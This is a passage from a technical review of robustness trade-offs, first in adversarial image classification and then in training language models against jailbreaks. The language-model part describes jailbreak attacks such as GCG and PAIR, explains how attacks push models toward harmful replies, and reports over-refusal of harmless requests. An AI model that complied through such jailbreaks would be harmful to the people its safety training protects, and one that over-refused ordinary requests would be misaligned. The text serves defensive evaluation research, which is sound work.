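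On the right-hand side, the attacker can use a separate change against each network, which can only help. The averages of the two minima over all pictures are the robust accuracies $r_A$ and $r_B$, so the mixture's robust accuracy is at least $(r_A + r_B)/2$.

Suppose network A has 86.5% clean and 46.6% robust accuracy, and network B has 82.5% and 48.5%. These are rounded results that Pang and colleagues got with and without early stopping of the training attack. A new method with 84.5% clean and 47.2% robust accuracy is worse than choosing between A and B by coin flip, which gives the same clean accuracy and at least 47.55% robust accuracy. A paper could still present the method as a new compromise, because it is more robust than A and more accurate on clean images than B, so neither dominates it.

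The 0.35-point difference is about one standard error of the difference between two single runs, when each has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The new method might therefore match the coin flip after retraining, but these results don't support the claim that it improves the trade-off.

The mixture may do better than the bound, because a change that fools A may not fool B. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives limits on how much better. With two networks, the mixture's error rate under attack cannot be lower than half that of the weaker network, unless the stronger network's error rate is already below that level. Here A errs on 53.4% of images under attack, so no random mixture of A and B can exceed 73.3% robust accuracy.

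The proof requires that the attacker cannot influence the random choice of network. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) includes this requirement in its definition by making the choice independent of the input. If the program derived the choice from the pixels, an attacker could adjust the picture until the program chose the weaker network. An attacker who may submit the same picture many times also has an advantage, because the program chooses again each time. The bound also applies to true robust accuracy, so if AutoAttack overestimates the robust accuracy of A or B, the guarantee is correspondingly lower.

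Choosing network A with probability $w$ and network B otherwise gives a clean accuracy of $w c_A + (1-w) c_B$ and a robust accuracy of at least $w r_A + (1-w) r_B$, where $c$ and $r$ are each network's clean and robust accuracies. Varying $w$ from 0 to 1 covers the straight line between the two networks on a plot of clean against robust accuracy. A method therefore improves the trade-off only if it lies above every line between existing results.

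Some of Levi and Kontorovich's results fail this test. Raising the weight on DBAT's adversarial classes to 8, from a default of 1, gave 92.56% clean accuracy and 45.91% under AutoAttack. Randomly choosing default DBAT 38% of the time and Generalist otherwise gives the same clean accuracy and at least 48.0% robust accuracy. Weights of 2, 4 and 6 also give 1.3 to 2.5 points less robust accuracy than mixtures of these two models with matching clean accuracy. Default DBAT passes, because no mixture of the other methods with an ordinary network comes near 40% robust accuracy at 95% clean accuracy.

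### Ways to rank two curves

If one method's curve of robust accuracy against clean accuracy lies above another's everywhere, that method ranks higher. If the curves cross, or if each method has only one result, ranking the methods requires an assumption about how often attacks occur.

| Rule | Quantity compared | Assumption about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | weighted average of clean and robust accuracy | the weight is the share of inputs that are attacked |
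| Matched clean accuracy | robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy | none, once the user has fixed an acceptable clean accuracy |
| Area under the curve | average robust accuracy over a range of clean accuracies | every point in the range is equally likely to suit the user |
| Accuracy across perturbation sizes | average accuracy over several limits | attackers use every limit equally often |

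The weighted score makes its assumption explicit. If attackers alter a share $\pi$ of all inputs, a network with clean accuracy $c$ and robust accuracy $r$ answers correctly on a share

$$(1-\pi)\,c + \pi\, r$$

Network A beats B on this score if $4.0(1-\pi) > 1.9\pi$, that is, if fewer than 68% of inputs are attacked. Errors under attack may also do more harm than ordinary ones. If 1% of inputs are attacked, B is better only if an error under attack does more than about 200 times as much harm as an ordinary error. A simple average of clean and robust accuracy treats half of all inputs as attacks, which would be extreme for most applications.

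The weighted score also addresses the objection that nobody wants to deploy a random choice between A and B, as the mixing bound assumes. For every value of $\pi$, the new method scores less than the average of A's and B's scores, so it scores less than the better of the two. Anyone who knows roughly how often attacks occur would do better with whichever of A or B scores higher at that rate. The new method could still suit someone who needs at least 84% clean accuracy and cannot use a randomized network, since B falls short of that accuracy and A is slightly less robust than the new method.

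Matching clean accuracy is most natural when an application requires a particular level of it. The researcher adjusts each method until both have, say, 87% clean accuracy, and then compares their robust accuracy. Training networks to hit an exact value is tedious, but the mixing bound lets the researcher interpolate linearly between the accuracies of two trained networks, because a mixture of the two can achieve the interpolated value. The result applies only at the chosen level of clean accuracy.

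Comparing methods by the area under the curve avoids the need to choose a level, but the result depends on the range covered. On the TRADES curve, a step that gains $\rho$ robust points per clean point lost is worthwhile only if more than $1/(1+\rho)$ of inputs are attacked. This threshold is 14% for the first step in the table and 75% for the last. More than half of the curve's width lies beyond a weight of 1, where increasing the weight further is worthwhile only if at least a third of inputs are attacked. A method could therefore have the largest area mainly because of settings that few people would use.

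Averaging over perturbation sizes has a similar problem. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports accuracy at five perturbation limits for networks trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Sampling clean images more often changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 by the following amounts, in percentage points.

| Network | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
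|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +0.69 | +0.57 | +0.14 | +0.14 | +1.40 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | +0.37 | −0.49 | −0.30 | −0.53 | −1.64 |

The change helps the smaller network at every limit. For the larger network, the plain average over the five columns falls by 0.5 points, but attacked inputs make up four fifths of the weight in that average. If only 5% of inputs were attacks, spread evenly over the four limits, the change would help the larger network slightly. The full set of accuracies is more useful than any average, because readers can apply their own weights.

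Combined scores can also hide which attack the researcher used. Levi and Kontorovich report F1-robust scores, with DBAT first at 0.710 and Generalist second at 0.685. A plain harmonic mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack reverses the order, with 0.56 for DBAT and 0.67 for Generalist. On the weighted score with AutoAttack, DBAT is the better choice if fewer than 24% of inputs are attacked. Bunzel does not combine the two accuracies, arguing that any single number hides information.

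### How far robust networks fall short of ordinary ones

Papers on robust training usually compare a network's clean accuracy only with that of other robust networks, so readers cannot see how much clean accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness. Bunzel's benchmark, VanillaBench, compares all 186 networks on four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary ("vanilla") networks. The last column uses only robust networks for which Bunzel found the published accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

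| Images and limit | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary network | Same gap, ten most robust networks | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 87.49% | 12.0 points | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, total size 0.5 | 91.79% | 7.7 points | 5.7 points | 4.0 points (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 66.61% | 29.5 points | 21.2 points | 14.0 points (10 networks) |
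| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 73.12% | 17.9 points | 13.1 points | 8.5 points (30 networks) |

The most robust networks have smaller gaps than the average entry, so robustness and clean accuracy rise together across the leaderboard. This is consistent with the trade-off, which concerns the effect of changing one setting while everything else stays the same. The top entries used larger networks and more training images, which can improve both robustness and clean accuracy.

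For about half of the networks, Bunzel had to use a related architecture as a stand-in, which seems to have caused an error on CIFAR-100. The most robust network there has 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed gap of 20.21 points, which implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34% for the stand-in. Bunzel lists exactly the same figure for that stand-in on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The average gap of 17.5 points that includes stand-ins is therefore probably too large. The 14.0 points in the table are more reliable, although they come from only ten networks.

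On ImageNet, the measured gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust networks may be too small. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from networks trained with an original recipe, although better-trained versions of some architectures were available. These undertuned baselines favour robust training. Only two of the 186 robust networks were more accurate than their matched ordinary network, by 0.40 and 0.39 percentage points, and the first of these comparisons used a substitute for the matched network.

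### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Tsipras and colleagues proved that for some kinds of data, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In their example, each input has class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time. Many weak features are each slightly correlated with the class, with a mean of $+\eta$ for class +1 and $-\eta$ for class −1, and a standard deviation of 1.

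With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, each feature is almost useless on its own, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01 and indicates the right class more than 99% of the time. An attacker can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03 by changing every feature by 0.06, which makes a classifier that relies on it almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without this attack.

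This trade-off applies to every classifier. A classifier that is 99% accurate errs on only 1% of inputs, but the strong feature is wrong on 5%, so the classifier must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of those. If an attacker takes an input whose strong feature is right and flips the weak ones, the result looks just like an input whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time and errs. It classifies at most a fifth of the 95% correctly, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%. In general, a classifier with clean error $e$ has a robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$, where $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution itself.

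Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example. Inputs lie on a line, and the class alternates in strips as wide as the largest change the attacker can make. A classifier with no clean errors fails on every input under attack, while one that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

Neither example proves anything about photographs. In the striped example, an allowed change can alter the true class, but a change of 8/255 hardly ever turns a picture of a cat into one of a dog. If any two pictures of different classes differ by more than twice the allowed change, a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) cite researchers who argue that clean accuracy and robustness are compatible on the standard benchmarks.

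Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this reply, arguing that even if such a classifier exists, current networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile features that robust training removes. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites later work that also attributes the trade-off to predictive but non-robust features.

The disagreement arises partly because some claims are about whether a perfect classifier exists and others are about whether current training can find it. The experiments suggest that the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, raising the TRADES weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training even improved clean accuracy on MNIST when there were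 very few training images. The benefit disappeared as the training set grew, which fits their view that a shortage of data doesn't cause the conflict.

Some researchers use extra data to reduce the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses an ordinary network to label additional images, then trains a robust network on them, for example with the TRADES loss. Even if some trade-off were proven unavoidable, such gains would still be possible, because current networks may be far from the limit.

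### Mixing networks after training

A coin flip between a robust network and an ordinary one is a poor compromise, since the ordinary network contributes almost no robustness. Bai and colleagues found that averaging the two networks' outputs works much better. If $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the probabilities that the ordinary and the robust network assign to class $i$, the mixture uses

$$(1-\alpha)\,g_i + \alpha\,h_i$$

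with $\alpha$ between one half and one. At worst, an attacker makes the ordinary network put all its probability on one wrong class, which adds $1-\alpha$ to that class. The mixture still answers correctly if the robust network prefers the right class by a margin $m$ with $\alpha m > 1-\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.6$, the margin must exceed 0.67.

Mixing an ordinary network with a robust one works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. In one of Bai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the median margin was 0.93 for correct answers under attack and 0.38 for mistakes on clean images. The ordinary network can therefore correct many of the mistakes on clean images while overruling few of the correct answers under attack. Mixing TRADES networks with weights of 0 and 6 gave a clearly better trade-off curve under PGD than training new TRADES networks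 with weights of 0.1 and 0.3.

The full version of adaptive smoothing adds a small network that detects signs of an attack and adjusts $\alpha$ for each picture. A year later, *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that needs no further training. It transforms the robust network's outputs with a formula that makes confident answers more confident and doubtful ones less confident. The formula has three adjustable numbers, and searching 512 combinations of them takes seconds once an attack on a small set of pictures has supplied the outputs.

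On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over its robust network and lost 0.87 points under attack. Adaptive smoothing, with the same two networks, gained 9.99 and lost 3.95. Neither method dominates, since adaptive smoothing gained more clean accuracy but lost 4.5 times as much robustness, the difference Bai and colleagues emphasize. MixedNUTS passes the coin-flip test because it lost far less than 3.1 points, the most that a random mixture of adaptive smoothing and the original robust network with the same clean accuracy is guaranteed to lose. Adaptive smoothing still has the higher weighted score if fewer than about 41% of inputs are attacked.

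Averaged outputs lack the coin flip's general guarantee. Suppose A withstands attacks on one half of the pictures and B on the other half, and each is extremely confident when wrong. The coin flip keeps at least 50% robust accuracy, but the average could fail on every picture. Mixtures therefore need to be tested with attacks designed for them. This matters especially for MixedNUTS, which turns the ordinary network's output into a bare choice of class and so removes its gradient. Its robustness figures come from a version of AutoAttack adapted to get around the missing gradient. Adaptive smoothing depends on recognizing attacks, and its robustness has been shown mainly against the types used in its training.

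The mixtures are also larger than a single network. To check whether size explained the gain, Bai and colleagues trained a TRADES network as large as MixedNUTS, and it did no better than the smaller one. But they left the other training settings unchanged and suggest that the schedule no longer suited the larger network, so this baseline was probably undertuned. In the main comparisons, the ordinary network was also trained on extra data. The comparison that starts from two TRADES networks avoids this second confound and is better evidence that mixing itself improves the trade-off.

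## Confounds in training language models to resist jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Robust training for language models aims to lower the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides an attack worked. The idea is the same as in PGD adversarial training, but the results are harder to compare. Most CIFAR-10 networks start from random weights and learn from the same 50,000 photographs, whereas language-model methods start from different pretrained models and differ in the refusals and harmless conversations they train on and in their fine-tuning setup.

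### Where the attack acts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability $p_\theta(y\,|\,x)$ to each possible reply $y$ to a prompt $x$. Robust training pairs each harmful request $x$ with a refusal $\tilde y$ and a harmful reply $y$, which is usually an opening that agrees to help. Attacks on language models usually look for the altered prompt $\hat x$ that makes this particular $y$ most likely, whereas an attack on an image classifier only has to cause a wrong answer.

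R2D2, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced, attacks the text itself and minimizes

$$-\log p_\theta(\tilde y\,|\,\hat x) \;-\; \log\left(1 - p_\theta(y\,|\,\hat x)\right) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u\,|\,x_u)$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third keeps the model useful by training it on good answers $y_u$ to harmless prompts $x_u$. Tokens, unlike pixels, cannot change by small amounts, so the attack, GCG, has to try many substitutions. Attacking one prompt takes about 20 minutes on a model with 7 billion weights. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and improves eight of them slightly at each training step.

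A cheaper option is to attack the embeddings, the vectors into which the model converts tokens before processing them. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use PGD to add a small change $\delta$ to the embeddings $E(x)$, even if no real text corresponds to the result. In the notation of Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, their method CAT minimizes

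$$-\alpha \log \frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\,|\,E(x)+\delta)}{p_\theta(y\,|\,E(x)+\delta)} \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u\,|\,x_u)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much safety counts. A second method, CAPO, needs no harmless data. It minimizes $\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$, where

$$h = \log \frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\,|\,E(x)+\delta)}{p_0(\tilde y\,|\,x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y\,|\,E(x)+\delta)}{p_0(y\,|\,x)}$$

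measures how far training has shifted the original model $p_0$ from the harmful reply towards the refusal. Because the loss aims for a fixed shift instead of the largest possible one, it discourages the model from drifting into refusing everything.

Latent adversarial training applies the attack deeper in the model, to the activations $a(x)$ of a hidden layer. Xhonneux and colleagues describe an early version that has no harmful target and solves $\min_\theta \max_\delta -\log p_\theta(\tilde y\,|\,a(x)+\delta)$, where $\tilde y$ is the desired answer. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT combines embedding attacks with some text attacks and uses about as much compute as CAT. In the notation above, some of MixAT's training examples use $E(x)+\delta$ and others use $\hat x$.

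The attacker can also be a second language model that learns during training. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, update the two models in turns. Let $A$ be a judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how fully a reply serves a harmful request, and $H$ a score for helpfulness on harmless requests. The defender maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[1 - A] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[H]$$

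while the attacker maximizes $A$ along with a score for the quality of its prompts.

Attacking embeddings saves a great deal of compute. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 takes 299 times as much compute in total as CAPO. They assume 2,000 training steps for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would reduce the ratio to about 75 if the rest of the count is right.

The protection also carries over to real text. CAT raised average robustness to text attacks on every model that Xhonneux and colleagues tried, although one attack still often succeeded on two of them. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation this high would give with only four models, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Fu and Wang offer a theoretical reason. For a simplified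 linear model, they prove that an upper bound on the error under input attacks falls as the embedding changes used in training grow.

### Attacks unlike the one in training

GCG, the attack used in R2D2's training, had a success rate of 5.9% against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2's robustness improved less against attacks that work differently, such as PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request in ordinary English. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against a model trained with CAT.

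*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the target replies that the dataset supplies. GCG and several other attacks push the model to begin its answer with these replies, and R2D2 was trained against them. PAIR relies on them much less. A comparison that used only GCG would therefore favour R2D2, just as a PGD test favours an image classifier that masks its gradients. Mazeika and colleagues themselves conclude that training may need several diverse attacks.

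Training an attacker alongside the defender doesn't guarantee diverse attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker tended to settle on a narrow range of prompts, which may leave the defender exposed to others. To address this, *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) rewards the attacker for covering a grid of 120 combinations of harm category and writing style, and keeps retraining the defender on past attacks that worked. In separate ablations, the attacker covered only 34.7% of the grid without the reward, and early attacks succeeded 3.4 times as often without the retraining on past attacks as they did against the full system.

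### What else differs between the models

The table lists the most common differences between two language models in a comparison.

| Difference | How it can look like robustness | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | One model refused more before training began | Start both methods from the same weights and test the untreated model too |
| Refusal data | Harmful requests paired with refusals can teach refusal without any attack | Same data, loss and steps, with the attack switched off |
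| Harmless data | Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken the baseline's refusals | Same harmless data for both methods |
| Adapters or full fine-tuning | Different weights change, so one model may keep more of its original behaviour | Same trainable layers and numerical precision |
| Chat template | The model refuses inside the template but looks useful outside it | Same template for harmful and harmless prompts |
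| Steps | More training on refusals can produce more refusals of every kind | Equal steps, or results at several training lengths |

The base model can matter more than the method. In Fu and Wang's experiments, GCG succeeded in 84.6% of attempts against untreated Vicuna 7B but only 11.2% against untreated Llama 3.1 8B. CAT reduced Vicuna's figure to 12.6%, which is still higher than untreated Llama 3.1's, so comparing those two models would wrongly suggest that CAT doesn't help.

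Mazeika and colleagues compare R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, which comes from the same base model. But R2D2 also trained on harmful requests paired with refusals, so the two models differ in both their training data and the use of an attack. To separate these effects, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO but without the attack, and it became no more robust. At least for this model and dataset, CAPO's gain in robustness came from the attack.

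Harmless data can confound a comparison by making the baseline worse. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on everyday questions and answers unrelated to safety. Both models then complied with many more harmful requests. A robust method that beats such a baseline may only have avoided this damage. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on its own answers to the same questions. This did much less damage, so most of the damage came from the content or style of the new answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

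Two papers can also use the same name for different procedures. Both CAT papers train adapters, which are small matrices added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. Xhonneux and colleagues add adapters to all linear layers of a model stored at 4-bit precision, whereas Fu and Wang add them only to the embedding layer and part of the attention layers.

R2D2 and CAT differ in their loss as well as their attack. CAT penalizes $\log p_\theta(y\,|\,E(x)+\delta)$ directly, while R2D2 uses $\log(1-p_\theta)$. When Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's term in their own method, they could not find a model that was both robust and useful. CAT's lead over R2D2 therefore does not measure how much embedding attacks contribute.

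### A case with a missing control

Based on their theory, Fu and Wang propose ER-CAT, which adds a term to CAT to even out the singular values of the embedding matrix. They measure usefulness by how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed older model.

| Base model | GCG success, CAT | GCG success, ER-CAT | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
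| Mistral 7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better balance between robustness and usefulness. However, they set the safety weight $\alpha$ to 0.1 for ER-CAT and 0.5 for CAT. A lower safety weight alone could make a model more useful and slightly less robust, which is what happened with Vicuna. It explains the Llama 2 result less well, because there ER-CAT was more robust and about equally useful.

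The missing control is CAT with $\alpha = 0.1$. The ablation varies the strength of the new term from 0.2 to 1.0 but never sets it to zero. The ablation results also suggest a lot of noise. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded in 16.4% of attempts at a strength of 0.5, 30.0% at 0.6 and 17.0% at 0.8. If these jumps come from chance differences between training runs, the noise is larger than every GCG gap in the table.

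### Leakage from test data, targets and judges

Leakage occurs when a model learns something about the test during training that a real attacker would not reveal. Beyer and colleagues warn that a model will look more robust than it is if it was trained on the test's prompts and target replies, or on very similar ones. Using different prompts for training and testing does not fully prevent this, because the target replies can still be similar. Nearly all targets in HarmBench begin with "Sure, here".

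Beyer and colleagues looked for traces of such training using a harmless request to write a blog post about a programming library. They measured each model's loss on a reply that began with "Sure, here's a blog post". Models trained with CAT, latent adversarial training and another defence had extremely high losses. The researchers think this is probably because the training data contained similar openings. These models seem to have learned to avoid the phrase even in harmless replies.

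This means that attacks that try to produce that phrase start further from their goal and may run out of steps, even if the model would have complied in other words. But the experiment measured the loss on one harmless prompt, without any attack, so it doesn't show how much leakage lowers attack success. To measure that, researchers could attack the same model twice, once with target openings from its training data and once with new ones.

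Models can also learn to refuse requests because of their phrasing. R2D2's training prompts were mostly commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when they asked politely. Polite wording also got it to answer a dangerous request. A test set written as commands would miss this failure, so the researchers built a second one with polite versions of the harmful requests.

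Leakage between training and evaluation can also come through the judge. In DACE, the model Qwen3Guard supplied the training reward and also scored the main results. Yu and colleagues therefore rescored their models with two judges not used in training. The table shows attack success for DACE and MAGIC, an earlier method with a co-trained attacker, on the largest test, which has 2,000 prompts.

| Judge | MAGIC | DACE | Lead of DACE |
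|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, also used in training | 19.8% | 6.8% | 13.0 points |
| WildGuard | 46.7% | 25.7% | 21.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 25.7% | 0.5 points |

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the success rates in their main results are no longer near zero under a different judge, and stress that DACE still ranks first. On this test, though, its lead shrinks to well within sampling error when GPT-4o is the judge. DACE kept a five-point lead under the same judge on HarmBench's jailbreaks, so its advantage does not depend entirely on Qwen3Guard.

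### Over-refusal as the counterpart of clean accuracy

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Papers should therefore also report over-refusal, meaning how often the model refuses harmless requests, which is the counterpart of lost clean accuracy in image classifiers. The hardest tests use harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to stab a balloon. Beyer and colleagues complain that many papers on defences report only tests of general ability. Over-refusal tests take much less compute than attacks because each prompt needs only one reply.

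Tests of general ability can miss over-refusal when they omit the chat template, the markers that a chatbot wraps around each message. Common tests of knowledge, such as MMLU, omit it, but safety tests usually include it. R2D2 looked useful without the template and robust with it. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that no real chatbot switches its template on and off to suit the request. With the template on, R2D2 refused many of their 40 harmless commands, while models trained with CAT or CAPO refused far fewer.

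The coin-flip test for image classifiers has a simple version for language models. Suppose a program refuses a random share $w$ of all requests and passes the rest to an untreated model. This multiplies by $1-w$ both the jailbreak success rate per attempt and the share of harmless requests that are answered. A robust training method should achieve a better trade-off between the two.

CAT on Mistral 7B passes this test for some attacks but not for others. It lowered the win rate from 91.0% to 15.8%. If a refusal never wins, random refusal would produce the same win rate by forwarding 17.3% of requests to the untreated model and refusing the rest. GCG would then succeed in 12.9% of attempts, compared with 7.4% against CAT, so CAT did better. But PAIR would succeed in 9.7%, compared with 12.2% against CAT, so CAT was no more effective against PAIR than random refusal.

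Over-refusal results can also depend on the judge. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model and Qwen3Guard as the judge, DACE answered 89.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a common over-refusal test, and MAGIC answered 93.2%. With WildGuard as the judge, the rates were 93.6% and 93.1%. DACE therefore appears to over-refuse more than MAGIC only when Qwen3Guard is the judge, and with 250 prompts, either gap could be noise.

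### Variation between seeds

Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds and tested the models on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights complied with 73% of the requests after training with one seed and 82% with another. A nine-point range over five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about four points. Part of this range seems to come from randomness in generating the replies, which alone could give a standard deviation of up to two points. Most settings varied less. The fine-tuning used harmless data that eroded the models' safety, so robust training may behave differently.

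Yu and colleagues measured seed noise in robust training directly. They trained DACE and MAGIC on Qwen2.5 7B with three seeds each and stated which gaps exceeded the noise. The last column below shows each gap divided by its standard error, calculated from their standard deviations.

| Measure, scored by Qwen3Guard except for the win rate | MAGIC | DACE | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
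| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 19.7 ± 1.6% | 6.9 ± 0.7% | 12.8 points | 13 |
| Attack success, DAN | 4.5 ± 0.4% | 0.5 ± 0.2% | 4.0 points | 16 |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 5.4 ± 0.7% | 2.5 ± 0.1% | 2.9 points | 7 |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 2.4 ± 0.8% | 0.1 ± 0.2% | 2.4 points | 5 |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | 33.2 ± 1.1% | 36.0 ± 0.7% | 2.8 points | 4 |
| Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | 94.2 ± 0.5% | 94.1 ± 0.2% | 0.03 points | 0.1 |

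The first five gaps are significant even with only three runs per method, and Yu and colleagues rightly treat the last gap as noise. They describe their main safety gaps as one to two orders of magnitude larger than the seed spread, but the ratios are only about 3 to 10 by their own measure, which divides each gap by the larger of the two standard deviations. The WildJailbreak gap, at 13 standard errors, is the one that almost vanished when GPT-4o was the judge.

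Most of the other DACE results come from single runs, and the baseline figures are quoted from the MAGIC paper. To check that this comparison was fair, Yu and colleagues trained MAGIC twice more and report differences of at most 0.75 points from the published results. Those differences match the average of the two new runs, but the individual runs differ from the published figures by up to 2.0 points. DACE also trains its defender on 96 prompts per step instead of 64, which increases the number of replies generated per round by 25%. A MAGIC run with 96 fresh prompts per step would show whether the larger batch explains part of the gain.

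### Variation between base models

Fine-tuning seeds account for only part of the randomness, because the base model's pretraining also depends on a seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares 150 models with 1 billion weights each. The team pretrained three base models on each of 25 datasets, then gave every base model the same ordinary safety training with two seeds. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, and correlated these rates between models.

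| What two models share | Correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Which jailbreaks work on a model depends mostly on its particular pretraining run. The strongest of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs with different safety-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. A defence tuned against the strongest attack on one base model may therefore target the wrong attack for another, even if both were trained on identical data.

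Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in overall failure rate between models to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the safety-training seed, although the uncertainty on each share is wide. Repeating only the fine-tuning does not measure the variance from the first two sources.

Comparing two methods on the same base model removes much of this variation and makes paired comparisons more precise. With a correlation of 0.984, pairing cuts the error from the choice of prompts to about 13% of its unpaired size, compared with 43% at a correlation of 0.811. Real comparisons would gain less, because two robust training methods change a model in more ways than reordering the training examples does, and because each reply adds its own noise.

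The two methods being compared have to start from the same weights, because sharing a pretraining seed is not enough. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on their own hardware, the new models were barely more similar to the original than models from a different seed were. Even with shared weights, the result may hold only for that base model. ER-CAT's win rate was nearly double CAT's on Vicuna but a third lower than CAT's on Llama 3.1, so a paper that tested only one base model could have reported either an increase or a decrease, depending on which model it used.

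## Measuring attack success against language models

Papers on CIFAR-10 all use the same 10,000 test images, and anyone can check whether a network's answer is right. For a language model, researchers have to choose the harmful requests, the number of attempts at each, the way the model generates its replies, and the person or program that judges whether an attack succeeded. Two papers that choose differently can report very different attack success rates for the same model.

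### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, the way a poll estimates the share of voters who support a party. To define that probability, a researcher must specify what counts as success, which population the harmful requests come from, and what conditions the attacker works under.

Two attack success rates can support a claim that one model is safer than another, or one attack stronger, if they meet two conditions. The underlying probabilities must be comparable, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Each rate must also measure its probability accurately, which they call measurement validity. A confidence interval covers only sampling error, so it doesn't show whether either condition holds.

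Different definitions of attack success rate are enough to violate the first condition. *HarmBench* defines it as the share of attack prompts that work, while many other papers use the share of requests for which at least one prompt works. Suppose an attack writes ten prompts for each of 100 requests, and exactly one of the ten works for each request. The success rate is 10% counted by prompt and 100% counted by request.

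Badly chosen requests violate the second condition. One benchmark that Chouldechova and colleagues examined has 160 supposedly harmful requests, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Many were harmless, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, and seven were borderline. On such a test, a robustly trained model would score better for refusing harmless requests.

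### One attempt or the best of many

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A 2% chance per attempt becomes 87% over 100 attempts, although the model is exactly as safe as before.

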